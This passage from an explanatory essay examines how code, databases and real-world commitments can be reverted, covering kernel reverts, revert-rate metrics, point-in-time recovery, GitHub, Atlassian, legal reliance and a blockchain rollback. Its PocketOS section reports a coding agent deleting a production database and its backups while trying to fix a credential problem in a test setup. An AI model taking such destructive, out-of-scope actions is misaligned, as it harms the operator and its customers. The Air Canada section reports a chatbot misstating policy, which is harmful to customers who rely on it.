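In other ways the case makes withdrawal look easier than it usually is, because the patches were so small. Kroah-Hartman's 190 reverts added 306 lines and deleted 826 across 204 files, an average of about six lines each. Most of the original patches added a missing check or released memory in a single driver. Other programmers had little reason to build on such fixes, so little code depended on them even after two or three years. The pricing change was smaller still, but other programs used its result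 within a day. If the university had written a memory allocator or a file system that the rest of the kernel relied on, reverting it would not have been easy.

The kernel also had plenty of people who could judge the patches. David Wheeler, another commenter at LWN, counted 85 reviewers in the board's report, or about five commits for each reviewer. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI had more than 200 pull requests by agents for each engineer. Those pull requests were probably larger than six lines, and human review had been optional, so they might include code that no person had ever read.

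The case is therefore good evidence that distrust of a contributor is a poor reason to remove a particular commit, and that sorting even small commits takes a lot of effort. It provides little evidence about how much would break if others had built on the commits.

### How often people revert code that AI wrote

The university's commits were a small part of the kernel, but at some companies AI now writes most of the code. Anthropic states in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the amount of code is a poor measure of how important each part is. But if the figure is roughly right, Anthropic could not remove everything Claude has written recently and expect its software to still work. It could only revert particular changes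 or roll forward.

In a July 2026 paper, He and colleagues found that revert rates stayed flat as output doubled. This is encouraging as agents write more code, because reviewers with twice as much to read might let a larger share of mistakes through. Still, a flat rate on twice the output means twice as many reverts. It is also unclear how well revert rates measure quality.

The revert rate is the share of merged changes that someone later reverts. If people revert only faulty changes, it is the product of three numbers:

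revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × share of faults that someone finds × share of found faults that people revert

The last number is below 100% because people can also roll forward. Two invented teams show how much the rate can hide:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that are faulty | 4% | 20% |
| Faults that someone finds | 75% | 50% |
| Found faults that people revert | 67% | 20% |
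| Revert rate | 2% | 2% |

Team 2 makes five times as many mistakes, but both teams revert 2% of their changes. Team 2 finds fewer of its faults, and when it does find one, other work usually depends on the faulty code already, so the team repairs the code with a new commit instead of reverting it. In the pricing example, a sensible company would do the same on day 10, and its history would show several new commits to the invoice module and the nightly job but no revert of A. The more later work depends on faulty code, the less likely the fault is to show up in the revert rate.

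So if the revert rate stays flat while output doubles, the code may be as good as before, or it may be getting worse while reverts become harder, with the two effects cancelling out. The rate alone doesn't show which. Lopopolo's team, for example, spent its Fridays cleaning up weak patterns that its agents had copied. The engineers probably did that by editing the code, in which case a count of reverts would not include that work.

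The Minnesota review gives a rough idea of how large the gap can be. About 64 of the 435 commits (15%) were faulty, and other developers had reverted or fixed 25 of them before the review. A revert rate calculated at the start of April 2021 would therefore have been 6% at most, and lower if it excluded commits that developers had fixed with new code. Most of the faulty commits were still in the kernel, and people found them only because an unrelated scandal made them look. Human researchers wrote these patches, so the figures don't measure how often agents make mistakes.

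Another possible measure is the survival rate, the share of an agent's lines that are still in the code after a given time. Unlike the revert rate, it also reflects repairs that rewrite the agent's lines, but it is an ambiguous measure of quality. Twelve of the Minnesota commits no longer mattered because developers had removed obsolete drivers and other old code, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the patches. A line that survives may be good, but it may also survive because nobody runs it, or because so much depends on it that nobody dares to change it.

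Counting repairs along with reverts would better measure how often changes need correction. Kernel developers make repairs fairly easy to count, because when they fix an earlier commit they often name it in a line that begins with "Fixes:". Mason and colleagues searched for these lines to find later work on the university's patches. A company could ask its people and agents to add these lines too, and then count how many of an agent's changes were reverted or fixed with new code.

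Even this would include only the faults that someone had found. To estimate the rest, a company would have to review a random sample of merged changes again. Ts'o saw a similar benefit in the Minnesota review. He described the 190 patches as something like a random sample of trivial patches from a university, and thought their bugs might show where the kernel's review process needed to improve.

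## Restoring data after others have written to it

Git can undo one commit and keep the later ones because it compares versions of the text piece by piece. Ordinary database recovery can restore the whole database to its exact contents at a chosen moment, but this removes everything people and programs have written since then, along with the mistake.

### Backups, logs and point-in-time recovery

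If a company makes a backup every night at 02:00 and an agent damages the database at 14:00, restoring the backup also removes the twelve hours of good work done before the agent acted.

Most databases can close that gap because they keep a transaction log, a list of every change in the order it happened. The log exists mainly for crashes. After a power cut, the database replays the last part of it to finish changes that had not fully reached the disk. Normally the database then recycles the old parts of the log to save space. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)*, a manual page for a widely used database, explains how to archive them instead and use them for recovery:

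1. Restore the latest backup that finished before the mistake.
2. Replay the archived log from that backup onwards.
3. Stop just before the mistake.

Point-in-time recovery can return a database to any moment since the backup, as long as no piece of the log is missing.

Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes how customers of the cloud host in the PocketOS case can restore a database to an earlier moment. They can restore a MySQL database to its state as recently as about a minute ago. The archive goes back roughly four weeks for PostgreSQL and seven days for MySQL, but never to before the customer turned the feature on. If a log file needed for a MySQL restore is missing, the restored database will not start, because it would otherwise run without some records and give no warning.

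The PostgreSQL manual gives the example of someone who deletes an important table at 5:15 pm on Tuesday and notices at noon on Wednesday. They recover the table by restoring the database to 5:14 pm on Tuesday, but later want to return to Wednesday morning. PostgreSQL starts a new "timeline" after each recovery so that the new log does not overwrite the old one, which makes the restore itself reversible if someone has kept the archive. But the user still has to choose between the table and Wednesday morning's work, because neither timeline contains both.

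### What a restore discards

The number of writes that a restore discards is roughly:

writes lost = write rate × time since the restore point

The time runs until the database stops accepting new writes, which may be well after someone has noticed the mistake.

Suppose an online shop's database receives 1,200 writes an hour, such as orders, payments and changes of address. At 14:00 on Monday, an agent assigned to tidy the customer records replaces 500 delivery addresses with wrong ones. The last backup before the mistake is from 02:00 that morning.

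| Time until the shop finds the error | Writes lost with point-in-time recovery to 14:00 | Writes lost with the 02:00 backup alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 200 | 14,600 |
| 1 day | 28,800 | 43,200 |
| 10 days | 288,000 | 302,400 |

In every row, the log saves the same 14,400 writes, made between 02:00 and 14:00. These are nearly all the writes that would otherwise be lost if the shop finds the error within ten minutes, but less than 5% of them if it takes ten days. Point-in-time recovery prevents the loss of writes made before the mistake, but not the growing loss of writes made after it.

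After 25 minutes, the restore discards one good write for each wrong address it corrects. After ten days, it discards 576 good writes for each one. Almost nobody would choose to restore by then, even though the backup and the log are intact.

The formula measures the number of writes lost, not their value. Losing a thousand updates to a page-view counter hardly matters, but losing one order means a customer pays for something and never receives it. Some writes are also easy to repeat because the person who made them is still there and remembers what they typed. Even so, the formula shows why the loss from a restore depends so little on how bad the mistake was. If the agent had damaged only one address, the restore would have discarded just as much later work.

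A database administrator can sometimes recover later changes as well, by replaying the part of the log that follows the mistake. MySQL's *Point-in-Time Recovery Using Event Positions* gives an example in which someone deletes a table called `cats` and then creates one called `dogs`. The administrator finds the deletion in the log, between positions 232 and 355. They restore a backup, replay the log up to position 232, and then continue from position 355. The database ends up with both tables.

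This works because deleting `cats` and creating `dogs` give the same result in either order. The wrong addresses in the shop are harder to undo. By default, when someone changes a record, MySQL logs the whole updated record. If a customer with a wrong address has since updated their phone number, the log entry for that update contains both the new phone number and the agent's wrong address, so skipping the agent's action and replaying everything else would bring the wrong address back.

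Replaying can also fail outright. In Waghmare and Sufi's test with a new table, skipping the agent's action would have left no table for the row that someone added later. The log records every change, but not which earlier changes each one depended on.

Another option is to restore the backup into a second database while the original keeps running, as Railway does. The customer can then switch to the restored copy or copy only the rows they need into the live database. For the shop, copying back the 500 old addresses would be far less disruptive than a full restore, if someone can tell which records are wrong and which customers have since corrected their own address.

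### GitHub, October 2018

After a network fault, GitHub, where many programmers keep shared repositories, had to choose between two sets of writes. No one had changed the data by mistake, but the incident shows how quickly returning to an earlier state can become unacceptable.

According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis*, maintenance on optical equipment cut the connection between the company's main data centre on the US East Coast and its network hub there. Engineers restored the connection after 43 seconds. By then, the software that manages GitHub's databases had begun to switch them to the West Coast. Each group of database servers has one primary that accepts writes and others that copy it. The software made West Coast servers the new primaries, and GitHub's applications started writing to them.

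Just before the switch, the East Coast servers had accepted some writes that never reached the West Coast. The West Coast servers were now accepting writes that the East Coast did not have. Neither site had a complete copy, so GitHub could not simply switch back.

Monitoring systems raised alarms within two minutes, and ten minutes after the break the engineers knew that the databases were in the wrong arrangement. By the time database specialists were working out how to switch back to the East Coast databases, the West Coast had taken nearly 40 minutes of writes. GitHub decided that, because of those writes, its only option was to roll forward, which it called "failing-forward".

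According to the analysis, one of the busiest clusters had 954 writes on the East Coast that the West Coast lacked. If the cluster received them at a steady rate during the 43-second break, it took about 22 writes a second. At that rate, it would have taken about 13,000 more by the ten-minute mark, when the engineers understood the problem and could first have made an informed decision, and around 50,000 by the end of the 40 minutes. Going back to the East Coast's data would have discarded about 14 times as many writes as it saved on this cluster at ten minutes, and about 50 times as many at 40 minutes.

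Rolling forward also disrupted service. GitHub's East Coast applications now had to send most of their database calls across the country, and they could not cope with the delay. The company knew that the site would be unusable for many people and accepted this to protect users' data. It also paused GitHub Pages, which publishes websites, and webhooks, which automatically notify other companies' systems of events such as new code.

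The repair used backups, but not in order to return to an earlier state:

1. Engineers saved the logs of the East Coast writes that had not reached the West Coast.
2. They restored East Coast servers from backups, which GitHub made every four hours.
3. The restored servers copied the newer data from the West Coast until they had caught up.
4. GitHub moved the primaries back to the East Coast and worked through the queue of paused jobs.

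Several of these databases held terabytes of data, and downloading and loading the backups took hours. GitHub tested the procedure at least daily but had never needed to rebuild a whole cluster this way.

Meanwhile, users kept writing data. About eight hours into the incident, GitHub estimated that it would need two more hours. Then the working day began in Europe and the United States, the write rate rose, and the copies took longer to catch up than the engineers had expected. At one point the copies were falling further behind. The engineers solved this by adding more servers to share the load.

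GitHub counted 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service. It also lost about 200,000 webhook messages, which expired while waiting in the queue.

That left the East Coast writes, of which there were only a few thousand. GitHub reported that it had lost no user data, but the week after the incident several teams were still going through the saved logs to decide which writes they could merge automatically and which they would have to discuss with users. In some cases the user had already repeated the action. The writes needed this review because each had been made without knowledge of what happened at the other site. For example, both sites might have given the same number to two different pull requests, or one user might have closed a discussion that another had since continued. Software can detect such conflicts but cannot always determine what the people involved would want.

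A service that stores weather readings, or anything else its sources can send again, might reasonably have gone back and accepted the loss of 40 minutes of data. But GitHub stored other people's work and could not ask millions of users to repeat what they had done that evening.

### Atlassian, April 2022

Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track tasks and share documents. In April 2022 it accidentally deleted the sites of 775 customers. A site contains all the Atlassian products a customer uses, so these customers lost them all at once.

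According to Atlassian's own review (2022), engineers wanted to remove an outdated app from customers' sites, but the team that requested the removal supplied the sites' ID numbers instead of the app's. The deletion command accepted either kind and gave no warning. Reviewers had checked that the script called the right command, but not what the numbers referred to. The first run, on 30 sites, went well because its ID numbers were correct. The next run deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes.

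Atlassian was in a good position to recover. It found the cause within an hour of the script finishing, and its backups and logs let it restore any of its data stores to any moment in the previous 30 days. Because the deleted sites were offline, nobody could write new data to them. Atlassian chose a restore point five minutes before the deletion, so the affected customers stood to lose little more than five minutes of data.

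Atlassian took up to 14 days to restore the data its script had deleted. It stores many customers' data together, and more than 99.6% of its customers were still working normally. Restoring a whole data store would have rolled back their work too. Even if Atlassian had done so when it raised the incident to its highest severity level, about five hours after the script began, the other customers in the shared stores would have lost about five hours of work. Engineers therefore had to extract the deleted customers' records from backups piece by piece and insert them into databases that others were using.

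The engineers had done this before for single customers, but never for hundreds. Their first method created an empty site for each deleted one and then filled it. Each new site had new identification numbers, but many other systems had stored the old ones, so the engineers had to find and change all those references, including the ones held by outside companies that make add-on apps. The method had about 70 steps, took around 48 hours for each batch of sites, and would have taken three weeks to restore everyone.

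On the fifth day, they proposed a second method that brought back the old records with their old numbers. References elsewhere then worked again without any changes, which removed more than half of the earlier steps. Restoring a site now took about 12 hours:

| | New identification numbers | Old identification numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | About 70 | Just over 30 |
| Time | About 48 hours per batch | About 12 hours per site |
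| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Period | 5–14 April | 14–17 April |

Other work depends on a record's identification number. If the record is restored with a different number, everything that refers to the old number breaks, even if the contents are perfect.

The deletion also removed information Atlassian needed to help its customers. Customers needed a valid site address to report an urgent problem, but their addresses no longer existed. Atlassian had also lost many of the administrators' contact details and spent days collecting them from bills and old support requests. More than 450 support engineers worked in shifts to check the restored sites.

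In the early restores, engineers picked the backups for 57 customers by hand and without a consistent rule, so some databases went back further than five minutes. An audit found the problem, and Atlassian recovered the missing data. By then the customers had their sites back and could be writing to them, so instead of restoring again, Atlassian had to contact them and help them add the missing data to what they already had.

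### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted PocketOS's main database on a Friday afternoon. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a test version of the system, it ran into a problem with a password or key and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume hosted on Railway. The volume held the real data, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

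Railway kept the volume's backups with the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old, and PocketOS restored it to get its customers working again. Crane noticed the deletion almost at once, so nearly all the lost data had been written before it. The same formula applies, but the time since the restore point was three months because the backup was that old.

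On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories at Stripe, a payment processor, and from calendars and confirmation emails. This partly worked because other systems had recorded some of the same events. A payment record can show how much someone paid and when, but it may not show which car they had reserved.

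After the restore, PocketOS's data also no longer matched the data in those systems. Rental companies that had signed up within the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out. Elnozahy and colleagues would call this an inconsistent state, since Stripe had a record of customers whom the database had apparently never created. PocketOS could restore its own data but could not roll Stripe back three months, and would not have wanted to, because the payments were real.

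Crane wrote his account that weekend, when Railway had still not told him whether it could recover anything. On 27 April, in a post that Tom's Hardware reproduces, he announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the company recovered the database and that the customer was running again "with all their data". Some reports are out of date because they leave out the recovery. For example, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) treats the three months of data as permanently lost.

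Abdelwahab does not say exactly how the data was recovered. He says that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another location for every customer, and that the agent's command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel. Either could explain the recovery.

He also does not explain what happened to the weekend's work. By the time the data came back, the rental companies had been using the three-month-old copy for a day or more and had re-entered bookings by hand. PocketOS then presumably had two databases, one complete up to Friday afternoon and one with the changes made since, much like GitHub's two sites. Someone would have had to combine them and remove the bookings that appeared twice, so the restore that got customers working again on Saturday complicated the more complete restore on Monday.

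A company should not count on such a rescue. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the website. Anyone who had asked on the day of the PocketOS deletion would probably have been told that the data was gone. Railway has since extended the recovery period to deletions through the programming interface.

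### When an old program cannot read new data

A restore gives old data to the current program, whereas reverting the program gives current data to an old version. The old version can fail even if the data is correct and nobody wants to change it.

Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* identifies changes in data format as the most common reason the company's engineers cannot go back to an earlier version. In one example, a new version of a program starts to compress data before saving it. Once it has saved a single compressed record, the old version is no longer safe to use, because it does not decompress what it reads. The old code is unchanged and the revert would merge cleanly in Git, but reverting the code does not restore the saved records to their old format.

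The company then has three unattractive options. It can restore the data to its state before the new version started, losing everything written since. It can convert the new records back to the old format, which is easy if the new version only compressed them but impossible if the new format leaves out information the old one included. For example, if the old version had separate fields for first name and surname and the new one stores the full name in one field, no program can reliably tell whether the "Ann" in "Mary Ann Lee" belongs to the first name or the surname. Or it can keep the new version and fix the problem with another update.

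Amazon avoids the problem by making such changes in two steps, a technique called two-phase deployment. Its example is a service that needs to switch its stored data from XML to JSON, another text format. The service runs on many servers, which receive the new version a few at a time so that the service never stops. The old and new versions therefore run at the same time for a while.

| Version | Can read | Writes | Can engineers go back one version? |
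|---|---|---|---|
| V1, the original | XML | XML | |
| V2, "Prepare" | XML and JSON | XML | Yes, because no JSON exists yet |
| V3, "Activate" | XML and JSON | JSON | Yes, because V2 can read JSON |

If the engineers went straight from V1 to writing JSON, servers still running V1 would fail as soon as they tried to read a new record. With V2 in between, every server can read JSON before any server writes it. If V3 turns out to be faulty, the engineers can return to V2 and keep all the data, because V2 reads both formats.

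Amazon cannot return from V3 to V1, because V1 cannot read JSON. It therefore waits between the two steps, usually for a few days, to make sure that V2 has no faults. It also checks that every server has received V2 before it continues, since one that missed the update would fail later. It keeps the ability to read XML until a separate program has rewritten all the old records.

The same approach works for messages between programs. In another of Amazon's examples, two servers signal to each other every five seconds to show that they are running. If a server receives no signal for more than five seconds, it closes the connection. A programmer who changes only the interval, to ten seconds, will cause servers with the old version to close their connections to servers with the new one. The safe order is to make all servers tolerate a ten-second gap before lengthening the interval.

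Engineers find it hard to tell from the code whether a change can be rolled back safely, so Amazon tests it. It installs the new version on about half the servers in a test system, then on the rest, and then restores the old version in the same two stages, with realistic traffic running throughout. If nothing fails at any stage, the engineers consider the change safe to roll back.

An agent could follow this procedure, and much of it is routine work that agents do well. But the wait between the steps gives people and programs time to use V2 long enough for faults to appear. An agent that wrote and installed both V2 and V3 in one afternoon would lose most of this protection, even though it followed the steps in the right order.

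The pricing change from dollars to cents was also a change of format, but one that is hard to notice. Both versions of the function return plain numbers, so a program that expects the other unit misreads them without failing. Amazon's test would probably not have caught this on day 0, because the invoice module and the nightly job did not exist yet. Going back to the old version would have caused no errors, so the change would have passed.

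Amazon's engineers also give each data format a version number and store that number with the data, a practice that would have helped more. If the pricing function had returned each amount with its unit, and the nightly job had stored both, the company could have seen on day 10 which totals were in cents and converted them without guessing. A revert would also have been less dangerous. Even if the colleague's invoice module still handled only cents, it could have checked the unit and stopped with an error when it received dollars, before billing a customer 20 cents for a $20 product.

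## Messages and commitments that other people have acted on

Storing a unit with every price would have made the company's own records easier to repair, but it would not have helped with the report sent to the client on day 4, because the client had already placed an order based on it.

### The output commit problem

Designers of fault-tolerant computers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Elnozahy and colleagues use "outside world" to mean anything that cannot be rolled back, such as a printer that has already printed a character.

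Suppose a bank's computer tells a cash machine to pay out $100, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the request. The account shows the full balance again, but the customer still has the $100. Recovery could roll back another program in the same system to before it received the payment, but it can't roll back a person. So before the cash machine pays out, the bank's computer has to ensure that it will never return to a state in which the payment did not happen. This is the output commit problem, which Elnozahy and colleagues credit to work Strom and Yemini published in 1985.

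The simplest solution is to write everything to permanent storage before each message to the outside world, but then every program has to wait. Strom and Yemini found a way to make only the outgoing message wait. Their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* on Google Patents, describes the method:

1. Each program numbers the messages it receives and carries on working while it copies them to a permanent log.
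2. Every message carries a list showing, for each program, the latest message it depends on, directly or through other programs.
3. The programs tell each other how far their logs have got.
4. A message to the outside world goes out only when the logs cover everything on its list.

In the patent's example, one program receives its message 6, which causes it to send a message to a second program. The second program receives this as its own message 3 and produces a page for a printer.

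| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest message the page depends on | 6 | 3 |
| Latest message in the log at first | 5 | 3 |
| Latest message in the log a moment later | 6 | 3 |

At first the page has to wait, because if program 1 crashed now, it would lose message 6, and the page would describe something the recovered system had no record of. The system can still discard the page, which has not yet been printed. Once message 6 is in the log, program 1 can always rebuild its state by replaying the log, so the printer can start.

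Replay works only if a program does the same thing every time it receives the same messages, which the patent assumes. AI models often give different answers to the same input, so an agent that used this method would have to log the model's answers along with the messages.

The patent allows one exception. If the receiver is a database that can hold a transaction open until it gets a final signal, the sender can send the message right away and tell the database later whether to commit or abort. In the worst case, the database wastes some work. For this purpose, a receiver set up in advance to undo its work is no longer part of the outside world. Most people who get an email from an agent haven't agreed to undo what they do in response.

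A more basic limit is that this method, like other message logs, protects against crashes but not against mistakes. In the pricing example, the nightly job had stored its totals safely before the report went out on day 4, so the report would have passed the test. To apply the same rule to mistakes, an agent would have to be sure, before sending a message, that nobody would later want to undo any step that led to it, and no log can establish that.

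### What it costs to withdraw a message

To keep their model simple, Elnozahy and colleagues treat the outside world as a single process that receives messages, stores nothing and never rolls back. In this model, every message that has left the system is equally final.

With people it is more gradual, because they go on to do things with what they have received. Lawyers call this reliance: acting on a statement in the belief that it is true. Suppose the client in the pricing example is a chain of shops. The client reads the report's cents as dollars and concludes that the product sells a hundred times better than it does. What the company has to do depends on how far the client has got:

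| What the client has done | What the company can do | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not opened the email | Delete it, if the mail system allows, or send a correction | The company, a few minutes |
| Read the report | Send a correction and hope that it arrives in time | Both, a few minutes each |
| Placed a large order | Agree with the client to cancel or reduce it | Mostly the company, which may have bought materials |
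| Rented a warehouse for the goods | Cancel the order and negotiate over the rent | The client, unless the company pays |

The email is the same in all four rows. If it had leaked a password, a correction would have been useless as early as the second row.

By the last row, much of the burden has moved to people who had no part in the mistake. The landlord has never seen the report and has a signed lease, which a correction from the company would not cancel. The company could pay the rent as a compensating action, but it first has to know that the lease exists. It can search its own code for programs that call the pricing function, but it has to ask the client how the report was used. Even the client may not know which of its decisions depended on the mistake. Perhaps it needed more storage anyway and would have rented the warehouse on the correct figures.

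This makes it risky to let the party that made the mistake decide whether to withdraw. That party can see what it would gain by withdrawing, but it can't see much of the harm to others and doesn't bear that harm itself. Markets and courts have therefore developed their own rules about when an action has to stand.

### Where markets and courts refuse to undo

On a stock exchange, people build on each other's actions within seconds. Suppose a trader means to sell shares at $50 but types $5, and the buyer resells them ten minutes later at $49. If the exchange then cancels the first trade, the buyer has sold shares it does not own and has to buy others to deliver.

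Exchanges do cancel such trades, but members have only a short time to request it. Under the rules that Nasdaq (2022) filed with the US securities regulator, a member must complain within 30 minutes of a trade to have it reviewed as "clearly erroneous". The limit can be up to 60 minutes for orders that came through another exchange. According to Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing*, an official may also choose to accept a complaint up to 60 minutes after certain trades at extreme prices, such as those outside normal trading hours.

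The complaint must explain why the trade is plainly an error. Nasdaq then notifies the other party, generally within another 30 minutes. A buyer may therefore have held the shares for about an hour, or already resold them, before hearing of the complaint.

The 30 minutes run from the time of the trade, even if the trader finds the mistake later. If an agent sells shares at the wrong price at 10:00 and its owner notices at 10:45, the ordinary deadline has passed, however obvious the error. The owner can only buy the shares back at the market price, which is a new trade and doesn't cancel the original sale.

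A notice from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes a 1999 change that gave traders 30 minutes to challenge trades made before 9:30 in the morning, and until 10:30 to challenge trades made between 9:30 and 10:00. Such deadlines are not a response to AI or even to high-speed trading. The SEC, the US securities regulator, says that in 2010 it approved a change that gave Nasdaq less freedom to depart from objective standards when it reviews trades. That makes it easier for a buyer to predict which trades will stand.

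With a fixed deadline, nobody has to prove what the buyer did with the shares, but the deadline will sometimes protect a buyer who has done nothing with them.

Courts deal with too many kinds of transaction to set a single deadline for reversing them, so they look at what the recipient did. In English law, and in many related systems, someone who receives money by mistake normally has to return it. But they have a defence, called change of position, to the extent that they honestly spent the money in a way they otherwise would not have.

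For example, an agent might pay a supplier's $5,000 invoice twice. The supplier believes the second payment is genuine and spends $2,000 of it on a staff bonus that it would not otherwise have paid. It may then have to return only $3,000. If it had spent the $2,000 on its usual electricity bill, it would probably have to return the full $5,000, because it would have paid that bill anyway. The court asks whether the spending would have happened without the mistake, which is the same question someone asks when computing a dependency closure.

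The defence covers only what the supplier spent in good faith, so it doesn't cover anything the supplier spends after learning of the error. A company that discovers a mistaken payment should therefore tell the recipient immediately, even before working out how much it is owed.

A similar limit applies to rescission, which means cancelling a contract and putting both sides back where they were before it. Someone misled into signing by the other side can often rescind, but generally not after an innocent third party has paid for rights in the property. Suppose a fraudster tricks an agent into selling a company van on credit, then resells it to a buyer who pays a fair price and suspects nothing. If the company has not cancelled the first sale by then, the buyer will normally keep the van. The company can still claim money from the fraudster, but it may recover very little.

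### An airline's chatbot

A firm can also have to pay when an outsider relies on wrong information from its software. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could still claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But Air Canada did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt booked a flight that day and left the next. Five days after the first booking, Moffatt booked the return flight, relying on the same answer.

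Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its site.

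An Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The update would help later customers, but Moffatt had flown almost three months earlier.

The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in if the chatbot had not misled them. Taken literally, that might have meant no journey at all, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Since the journey could not be undone, the tribunal compared what Moffatt had paid with what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare, and calculated damages of $650.88. In effect, Moffatt paid the price the chatbot had promised. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

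The decision is a limited guide to other cases. The sum was small, the tribunal decided on written evidence, and Air Canada did not submit the contract terms that it said protected it. A better-prepared company might have done better. The chatbot also only gave information, while an agent may send quotations or accept orders in a company's name. Still, the tribunal's reasoning depended on whether Moffatt could reasonably trust the answer, and customers seem to have at least as much reason to trust a formal quotation.

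The same test might help the pricing company. If its client had bought the product for years and suddenly saw sales figures a hundred times higher than usual, a court might expect the client to have asked about them before renting a warehouse.

### The Flow blockchain, December 2025

Moffatt's claim concerned one traveller and two flights. When people consider rolling back a whole network, thousands of outsiders may have acted on its records, and most may have had nothing to do with the error.

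Flow is a blockchain, a shared record of who owns which digital tokens. Many independent operators, called validators, keep copies of the record and agree on each new block of transactions. If enough of them agree to continue from an earlier block, they can return the entire network to that point.

In December 2025 an attacker found a way to copy tokens on Flow that should have been impossible to copy. Doubling a holding of about 0.02 tokens 42 times produced 87.96 billion counterfeit ones. Flow (2026) gives the timing in a technical post-mortem:

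| Pacific time, 26–27 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:25 | The attacker installs the first malicious programs. |
| 23:35 | The copying begins. |
| 23:42 | The attacker sends large amounts to exchanges, where people trade tokens for other currencies. |
| 00:06 | The attacker moves the first assets to other blockchains. |
| 01:30 | Flow gets the first signal that something is wrong. |
| 05:23 | Validators halt the network. |

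On 27 December Flow suggested rolling the network back, according to Cryptonewz's *Flow scraps blockchain 'rollback' plan after community backlash over decentralization* (2025). Going back to the start of the attack would have erased about 27,000 blocks, or six hours of everyone's transactions.

The main objections came from companies that run bridges. A bridge lets people move assets between blockchains: it takes tokens on one and pays out equivalent tokens on another. The trouble is that each blockchain keeps its own record, and Flow's validators have no power over the others. Suppose two honest users, Ann and Ben, each moved $1,000 across a bridge during the six hours, and Flow then went back to the start of the attack:

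| | After the rollback, on Flow | Still true on the other blockchain | Who is out of pocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann moved $1,000 out of Flow | She has her $1,000 back | She also has the $1,000 that the bridge paid her | The bridge |
| Ben moved $1,000 into Flow | His $1,000 has disappeared | He has already paid the bridge $1,000 | Ben, until the bridge refunds him |
| The attacker moved assets out of Flow | The counterfeit tokens are gone | The attacker has the real assets | The same people as before |

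The two blockchains' records would then be inconsistent, as PocketOS's and Stripe's were after PocketOS restored its old backup. Exchanges faced a similar problem, because a customer might have deposited genuine Flow tokens, sold them and withdrawn the money.

Alex Smirnov, a co-founder of the bridge operator deBridge, complained of "zero communication or coordination" from Flow before it suggested the rollback. He warned of unresolved liabilities for people who had moved assets in either direction. Other critics expected days of work to reconcile the records and warned of replays, in which someone resubmits a transaction that the rollback erased and the network carries it out again.

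Smirnov also predicted that a rollback would probably cost far more than the attack, as The Defiant's *Flow Back Online After Token Drops 40% on $4M Exploit* reports. He was an interested party, and whether he was right depends on how much legitimate money had crossed the bridges in those six hours. But deBridge does not hold its users' funds, and Smirnov said in Crowdfund Insider's *Flow Blockchain Faces Backlash Over Rollback Plan After $3.9M Hack* (2025) that his company would not lose money directly. He was worried about partners and users who had nothing to do with the attack.

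The rollback would not have recovered the main loss either, because about $3.9 million had reached other blockchains before the halt. It would have restored that money only in Flow's own record, although The Defiant describes the rollback as leaving the money intact.

Two days later, Flow dropped the idea of a rollback. It chose to keep all legitimate transactions because bridges and exchanges keep their own records, which a rollback would have contradicted. In its post-mortem, Flow describes the rollback as one of several options it had prepared and promises to distinguish proposals from decisions more clearly in future.

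Flow then rolled forward:

1. Investigators followed the counterfeit tokens from account to account and listed every account that might have received some.
2. Validators restarted the network from the point where it had stopped, with those accounts frozen.
3. Validators temporarily gave a governance council the power to take counterfeit tokens out of the frozen accounts and destroy them.
4. Flow began to repair the markets where the attacker had exchanged counterfeit tokens for genuine ones, partly with its own money.

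The list in the first step is a dependency closure, which is unusually easy to compute on a blockchain because every transfer is recorded. Even so, the first version had about 1,500 addresses, and further checks reduced it to 1,060. Most of the remaining accounts belonged to people who had unknowingly swapped ordinary tokens for counterfeit ones. Many got their accounts back within a day of the restart, once investigators found no counterfeits in them. This repair also inconvenienced innocent people, but they made up less than 0.01% of the network's accounts, whereas a rollback would have affected everyone who had used Flow that night.

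Outside the network, Flow had to ask exchanges to return the counterfeit tokens that the attacker had sent them, about 1.09 billion in all. By early January, three exchanges had returned 484 million, and Flow was still negotiating over the rest. At the end of the month, Flow (2026) announced that the council had destroyed 87.4 billion counterfeit tokens in total, but Flow could not recover the $3.9 million.

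### The DAO, 2016

The Ethereum blockchain faced a similar decision nine years earlier, and most of its users chose to take the money back. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in it and moved about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a second fund built on the same code. That code blocked withdrawals for several weeks.

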